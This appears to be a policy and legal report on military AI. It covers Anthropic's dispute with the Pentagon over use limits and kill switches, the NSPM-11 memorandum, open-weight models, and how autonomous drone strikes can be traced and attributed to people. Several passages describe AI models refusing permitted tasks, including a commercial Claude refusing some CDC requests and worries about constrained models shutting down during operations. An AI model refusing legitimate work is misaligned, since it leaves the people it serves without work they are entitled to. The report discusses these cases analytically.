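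Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on contractual limits. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon asked the company in autumn 2025 to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude could not yet conduct autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help move the work to another supplier.

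Defense Secretary Hegseth held that no supplier should have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, said Anthropic's leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. Units in combat might not have the time or the communications link to do that. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which excluded it from military contracts. In a memo supporting the designation, Michael warned that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation.

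The court found no evidence for that warning. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or see the military's prompts. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The limits on use were only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism.

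A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had suggested at the May hearing that the court could set aside the concern about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

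The appeals court's concern is more relevant to a disconnected device than Michael's is. A company cannot send a shutdown command to a drone that has no link, but a model trained to refuse certain tasks may still refuse them, and nobody could step in. In 2025, for example, a general commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Testing before deployment should catch many such cases. All models of this kind are also unpredictable, and the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

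In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because since 2018 the court has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

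### The federal rule against kill switches

The White House turned the Pentagon's concern into policy in June 2026 with a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency must end its contracts with any company that repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, unless the agency grants a waiver of at most one year.

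The memorandum's stated aim is that AI tools "will be available when they matter most". In an accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House also blames the previous administration's policy for making the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. A supplier can refuse a military request, as Elon Musk did in 2022 when Ukraine asked him to activate his company's Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack by drone boats. That decision concerned a communications link, but a supplier that controlled a drone's software could similarly stop an attack.

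The rule can delay corrections when the supplier is the first to find a fault. A company that discovered its software was mistaking buses for lorries would have to tell the government and wait for approval before correcting it on drones already in service. The wait is reasonable for most updates, since a hurried correction can introduce a new fault, but the government would need someone available to approve urgent ones.

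The rule may also conflict with other companies' arrangements. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its safety checks and can end its contract if the government breaks the terms. If it can change those checks without approval in a way that stops the military from using a model, it has the kind of power the rule forbids. Software that expires raises a similar problem. A supplier that issues the renewals can ground the fleet by withholding them. If the government issues them instead, an adversary may be able to ground the fleet by jamming, and the rule covers adversaries too.

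A drone could instead require two signatures on each update, the supplier's to confirm what the file contains and the government's to authorise its installation, so that neither could change the software alone. But a supplier could then block a correction by refusing to sign, so the government would probably want to keep the right to install updates without the supplier's signature in an emergency. It would also need to be able to write the correction itself. The Department of War's instruction requires enough intellectual property and data rights to modify and maintain software, but retraining a model may also require the original training data and people who know how to use them.

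Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz assess the memorandum in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, writes that the dispute with Anthropic raised the questions of who controls a deployed system and what it may lawfully do. The memorandum gives the government control, but leaves open whether companies, the executive, courts or Congress should set the limits on use; Nguyen favours Congress. Horowitz supports making commanders accountable, but doubts that the public will trust this White House to respect the checks that accountability depends on. He also asks what the country gains by depriving itself of a leading AI company's technology.

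### What open-weight models change

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it. An armed force that stores a copy can keep using it even if the developer objects or goes out of business. This largely satisfies the rule against kill switches, and NSPM-11 encourages agencies to adapt open-source AI. Open models also weaken the bargaining position of companies that want to impose limits, because the military can turn to an open model if one is good enough for the task.

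The developer of an open-weight model can set licence terms, but has little chance of discovering what a military does with the model in secret. Users can retrain the model so that it no longer refuses requests. If the developer finds a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone install it or find out who has the old one.

Russia's V2U drone reportedly uses YOLO models, many of which are free to download. Joseph Redmon, who led the development of the first YOLO networks, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer-vision research because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. Other developers kept working on YOLO, and he could not withdraw the versions he had already released.

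An armed force that adopts an open model becomes responsible for maintaining it. In its instruction, the Department of War tells its organisations to consider freely licensed open-source software before buying commercial products, but also to check who controls each project, how carefully its maintainers review changes, and whether a foreign adversary could influence it. After adopting a model, the force has to look for faults itself, retrain the model and test the result. It must also get each correction to drones in jammed areas, which is no easier with an open model than with a commercial one.

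## Can a decision be traced to a person afterwards?

The drone that lost its link 20 kilometres from a self-propelled gun might find a combine harvester instead, destroy it and kill the driver. An investigator would then have to establish who launched the drone, why it hit the harvester, and who is answerable for the death.

Investigators need different evidence to establish who launched a drone, why it hit what it did and who is answerable. Wreckage, radio intercepts and the direction of flight may show which army launched it. To explain the hit, investigators have to work out whether a human decision, the software, a broken component or enemy interference caused it, and more than one may have contributed. Deciding who is answerable is a legal and moral judgement, which also depends on what people knew and could have done.

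Even a complete record may not lead to punishment. After an American strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, investigators had the drone's video and could question the people involved. The US Air Force's inspector general blamed errors including confirmation bias and poor communication but found no breach of the law, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody.

### What an investigator needs

Five records would explain most of what happened to the harvester:

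| Record | What it would show | Why it may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Whether the pilot had chosen a real gun or had mistaken the harvester for one from the start | The crew agreed by voice and wrote nothing down |
| Mission limits | Whether the commander had allowed a search of farmland | The crew overwrote the settings before the next flight |
| Software version | Whether the drone had a fault that its makers already knew about | Headquarters has only the last version number it received |
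| Sensor record | What the camera saw, how the software scored it, and where the drone computed its position | The explosion destroyed it, and the drone never transmitted it |
| Link status | Whether anyone could still have called off the attack | The controller and the drone each logged only their own side, with different clocks |

With both the software version and the sensor record, engineers can run the same model on the same frames and check whether it labels the harvester as a gun. In *Killer Robots Beyond the Loop*, a paper for the Canadian Forces College, Bailey (2025) argues that designers should build accountability into autonomous systems from the start, partly through *explainable AI*, techniques that help people understand why a model produced a result. One of these, a saliency map, highlights the parts of a picture that most affected the output, and engineers need the original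 frame to make it. The map might show that the detector responded to the harvester's long unloading pipe, which looks a little like a gun barrel.

If the drone's and controller's clocks disagree, the logs can change who seems to be at fault. Suppose the pilot's controller logs an abort order at 14:02:13 and the drone logs the loss of its link at 14:02:16. The order probably arrived in time and the software ignored it. But if the drone's clock was five seconds fast, the link really failed at 14:02:11, before the pilot gave the order. Numbering every command avoids this problem, because the drone's log then contains the number of the last command it received, which doesn't depend on either clock.

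The evidence is often split between the two sides of the front, because the wreck falls near the target while the orders and settings stay with the unit that launched the drone. Ukrainian investigators could read the recognition software from the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, but any written approval for the mission is presumably in Russia.

Investigators can identify a weapon from its fragments without learning who used it. In January 2020 a strike on a military college in Tripoli killed about 30 students. A Libyan technical committee, whose findings the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reproduced, concluded that a drone had carried out the attack and that the fragments came from a Chinese-made, laser-guided Blue Arrow 7 missile. A year after the attack, a Libyan army committee said it had begun preliminary investigations aimed at prosecution, and urged the courts to keep trying to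 identify the perpetrators.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The same UN report started the dispute over the Kargu-2, the Turkish attack drone. In 2020 Libya's internationally recognised government, with Turkish support, was fighting the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The Panel, which was monitoring the arms embargo on Libya, listed the transfer of the Kargu-2 among Turkey's violations.

The Panel wrote that during the government's offensive, Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2". It added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with their operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

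Because the passage says "or", remotely piloted aircraft may have carried out any particular attack. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have had one. The passage gives no date, launching unit or number of victims for a Kargu-2 attack. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggests March 2020, and the government announced its offensive on March 27, but the Panel's list gives May 27 as the date it identified the drone's transfer to Libya.

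Some of the reported casualties may come from a misreading of the Panel's text. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová published by the ICRC, reproduces a Verge article by James Vincent. He correctly notes that the Panel never says outright that unsupervised machines killed people, but he also writes that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. In the Panel's text, those words follow a mention of Pantsir air-defence systems and appear to describe losses of that equipment.

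Experts drew different conclusions from the passage. Kallenborn, the drone warfare analyst, told The Verge that it "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to attack. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously but that nobody knew whether it had. He added that the government was firing howitzers and long-range missiles in the same battle, which makes it hard to attribute casualties to any one weapon. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that the software may only have locked on to and tracked objects in the video. In that case, the drone would have been more like a heat-seeking missile than a weapon that selects its own targets.

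Turkish officials denied that the STM drone had attacked autonomously. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes İsmail Demir, then head of the country's defence procurement agency, as saying that Turkish forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. STM's chief executive said that an operator presses a button to attack and can cancel until the drone strikes. The EurAsian Times reported him as saying that the autonomous technology was only for navigation and for telling people, animals and vehicles apart. STM's own publicity, quoted by The Verge, described onboard machine learning that could respond to targets including people. Both descriptions could be accurate if the software finds a person and then waits for the operator's command.

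Witnesses on the ground could not have told whether a Kargu-2 was operating autonomously, because it looks the same in either mode. UNIDIR warns that even examining a captured weapon's components may not reveal what it can do. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren't science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said the only real question was whether one operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against people. The best evidence would probably be the settings and command log on that operator's controller, but no such record appears to have become public.

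In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues that investigators should ask whether the drones could operate within the laws of war and whether commanders used them lawfully. He considers the argument over the first autonomous killing misguided. He writes that using a drone known to be unable to spare wounded or surrendering soldiers may amount to ordering that there be no survivors, which is illegal. An investigator applying his test to Libya would still need to know what the software could recognise and which mode the operator had chosen.

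### Records that outlast the drone

An army can secure the most important records before take-off. The approving officer can sign a file containing a picture of the gun, the mission limits, the software version and the lost-link behaviour, and leave a copy at the base. Jamming during the flight does not affect these records. The signature proves only that someone used the officer's key, so an investigator should also check whether the officer had time to read the file.

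The drone can record events after take-off in a *tamper-evident log*. The software gives each entry a fingerprint, a short number computed from that entry and the previous fingerprint. The number changes if anyone alters the data, so altering entry 40 changes its fingerprint and every later one.

Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute the chain or cut off its end. To guard against this, a protected chip can sign the entries, or the drone can send its latest fingerprint to headquarters whenever it has contact. A 32-byte fingerprint takes less than 0.03 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second. But the log also preserves false measurements. If spoofing moves the drone's computed position into the permitted square, the log will record that false position.

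When the link returns briefly, the drone can send only part of its record. Twelve minutes of video at 2 megabits per second is 180 megabytes, which would take 40 hours to send at 10 kilobits per second. A 100-byte summary for every ten seconds of flight, giving the drone's position, mode and highest-scoring detection, adds up to 7.2 kilobytes and takes about six seconds. A single 50-kilobyte picture takes another 40 seconds. For an attack drone, the link may never return, and transmitting may reveal its position.

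Short messages from an aircraft can show that it had a fault without showing how its crew responded. Air France Flight 447 sent 24 automatic maintenance messages in the last minutes before it crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Investigators learned from these messages that the airspeed readings had become inconsistent, but they learned how the pilots had responded only from the flight recorders, which searchers found on the seabed almost two years later.

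A small attack drone cannot carry the kind of armoured recorder used in airliners, but it could release a memory unit before its final dive. The unit would land near the target, so the enemy would probably find it first. Encryption would stop the enemy from reading the unit, but they could still hide it. Commanders may also resist paying for a device that could preserve evidence against them.

For the harvester strike, the four methods would give different results:

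| Method | What an investigator would learn | What might remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Signed approval and settings | Who approved the attack, on which gun and within what limits | Everything after launch |
| Tamper-evident log, if someone recovers it | The order of events, and whether anyone altered the record | Whether the measurements were correct |
| Short burst before impact | That the software gave an object a score of 0.97 as a gun, and where it computed the drone's position | What the object looked like, unless a picture got through |
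| Recovered recorder | The frames themselves, so engineers could rerun the detector | Why the commander chose those limits |

Comparing the records with the crater's location would help narrow down the cause. If the last burst gave a position inside the drone's square but the crater is 5 kilometres outside, its navigation was wrong. If other drones nearby recorded the same shift, spoofing is more likely than a broken receiver. If the crater is inside the square and the detector again labels the harvester a gun when engineers rerun it, the recognition software is the likely cause.

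### The responsibility gap

A full record might show that the software killed the driver even though everybody acted reasonably. The *responsibility gap* is the claimed situation in which a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held responsible.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control to predict and change its behaviour. The maker of an ordinary machine controls its design, and the operator controls its use. But a machine that learns can develop rules that its makers did not write and its operators cannot read. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they cause.

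Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered, and asked whom people could justly blame. The programmers may have warned the army that the machine could choose its own targets. The commander's orders did not determine what it chose. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and so concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

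Both arguments only partly fit today's drones. A typical onboard detector does not learn in flight, so people can test it beforehand and estimate its error rate. Unlike Sparrow's aircraft, it also has no reasons of its own for attacking. Matthias's point about unreadable rules still applies to the detector's parameters. But people can be responsible for a risk, such as driving with worn brakes, without being able to predict exactly how it will cause harm.

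### Commanders, states and developers

Nasu argues that AI creates no accountability gap because commanders are always accountable for the weapons they use and states must ensure respect for the law. Others add that developers have duties. The strength of these arguments depends on whether anyone expected the communications link to fail.

In one version of the harvester strike, the commander knows that jammers cover the last 20 kilometres and that farmers are bringing in the harvest, but launches the drone anyway. In another, the pilot plans to fly the drone manually in a sector with no jamming. A faulty connector cuts the link, and the drone starts searching for a target because that is its factory default when the link is lost. Neither the pilot nor the commander knows about this setting.

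Sparrow's objection that the commander lacked control is weak when the commander expected to lose the link. The commander chose to give up control at a known point and could have waited, used another weapon or set the drone to disarm. A commander who knew that similar drones had already hit tractors would have even less of an excuse.

Criminal liability is narrower than Nasu's general statement suggests. *Command responsibility* in the strict sense makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. A drone cannot commit a crime, so its mistake alone does not make a commander liable in this way. A prosecutor could instead charge the commander with ordering an unlawful attack, but this generally requires proof of intent or, before some courts, recklessness. A commander who honestly and reasonably believed the fields were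 empty would have committed no crime.

The criminal case against the commander is even weaker with the faulty connector. Nobody foresaw this particular failure, but every army knows that radio links fail, so somebody should have checked the lost-link behaviour before the first flight. An army can discipline or dismiss someone for that carelessness even if no court would convict them.

A state can be held responsible even if nobody identifies the guilty individual. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if they break the laws of war. This applies whether or not the commander expected to lose the link. But the victims must know which state launched the drone, and a reasonable mistake may not break the law. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has therefore proposed "war torts", under which states would pay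 for serious harm by autonomous weapons even if nobody had committed a crime.

States sometimes compensate victims without accepting liability. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims but did not admit legal responsibility. The settlement did not establish that any officer was at fault.

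Developers are most clearly at fault for the faulty connector and the dangerous default, because they could have prevented both. They have a better defence when the commander expected to lose the link, if they told the army how often the software mistook farm machinery for guns. If they concealed this, much of the blame is theirs. Victims may still be unable to win in court. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the United States and companies that helped build the ship's combat system, but a US appeals court rejected the case in 1992 because the deaths arose from combat.

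These replies leave a smaller gap than Matthias and Sparrow described. The remaining gap consists mainly of cases in which everyone took proper care and something rare went wrong, as when an artillery shell has a defective fuse. It should shrink as an army gains experience. Once an army knows that its software misidentifies 2% of civilian vehicles as guns, it can no longer call each new error unforeseeable, even if it cannot predict which vehicle will be next.

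### Naming a responsible person in advance

Some policies try to prevent a gap in accountability by naming a responsible person beforehand. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) requires an identifiable official, the *Accountable Officer*, to answer for the actions, decisions and outcomes of each AI-enabled function. The officer may be the manager of a military capability or the authority for its design. The role passes to another official as a system moves from purchase into service. Officials must document each transfer, and the outgoing officer must first record the system's known risks and limitations and explain them to the successor.

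Accountable Officers may delegate authority down the chain of command, but they remain accountable. Edwards cites the same principle as an old saying in Small Wars Journal. Under the Australian rules, all other officials also answer for their own contributions, so having an Accountable Officer would not excuse the commander who launched the drone.

These rules would help most with the faulty connector. The Accountable Officer must ensure that the system has appropriate human control and its users have suitable training. Both duties are relevant to a factory setting the crew didn't know about. The transfer documents might also show which official accepted the drone despite a warning about farm machinery. The policy calls for reviews after incidents, but it does not specify which incidents require one, whether anyone must publish the result, or what penalty an officer faces.

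Naming one person can also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on a human who had little control over an automated system. An Accountable Officer who has no money for testing and no power to ground the drones could be blamed in this way. The role is fair only if the officer can refuse or withdraw a system.

Blycha and colleagues propose building such rules into the machine. In their Autonomy Under Law Architecture, published in November 2026, an official registry would link each system to the organisation legally responsible for it, and to the Accountable Officer where the rules require one. A planner would write the mission plan partly as rules that a computer can check, and the system would record the officer who approved the plan as the person who set its scope. A dedicated onboard chip would block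 any manoeuvre outside those rules, with or without a communications link, and send back its records when contact resumed.

If the drone that hit the harvester had used this system, the registry would still hold the officer's name and the approved limits after the explosion. The record of each onboard decision would contain the version of the rules, the chip's result and a fingerprint of the input. The fingerprint can confirm that a surviving picture is genuine, but nobody can reconstruct a lost picture from it. Full "black box" recording is optional. The paper illustrates the design with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leaves lethal weapons to a later paper, so the design's usefulness for attack drones is untested.

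Naming a responsible officer helps little if nobody investigates. Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches of the laws of war, and customary law requires states to investigate suspected war crimes by their own forces. Both duties depend on somebody suspecting a violation. If a drone destroys a harvester behind enemy lines and sends nothing back, its own army may assume that it hit its intended target or crashed. Governments deleted traceability from the UN expert group's text, which would not require better records.

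States must investigate civil aviation accidents whether or not they suspect a crime. They keep the search for causes separate from the assignment of blame, which gives people less reason to hide mistakes. Reporting by the operator alone is less dependable. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 6 metres. The company knew this but omitted it from its report to the federal safety regulator, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

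Armed forces could similarly review every attack by a drone that was out of contact, without waiting for an allegation. Reviewers could get the list of flights from the launch file and use reconnaissance drones to look for craters. Some flights would remain unexplained, but armed forces could at least count them and stop recording them as hits.
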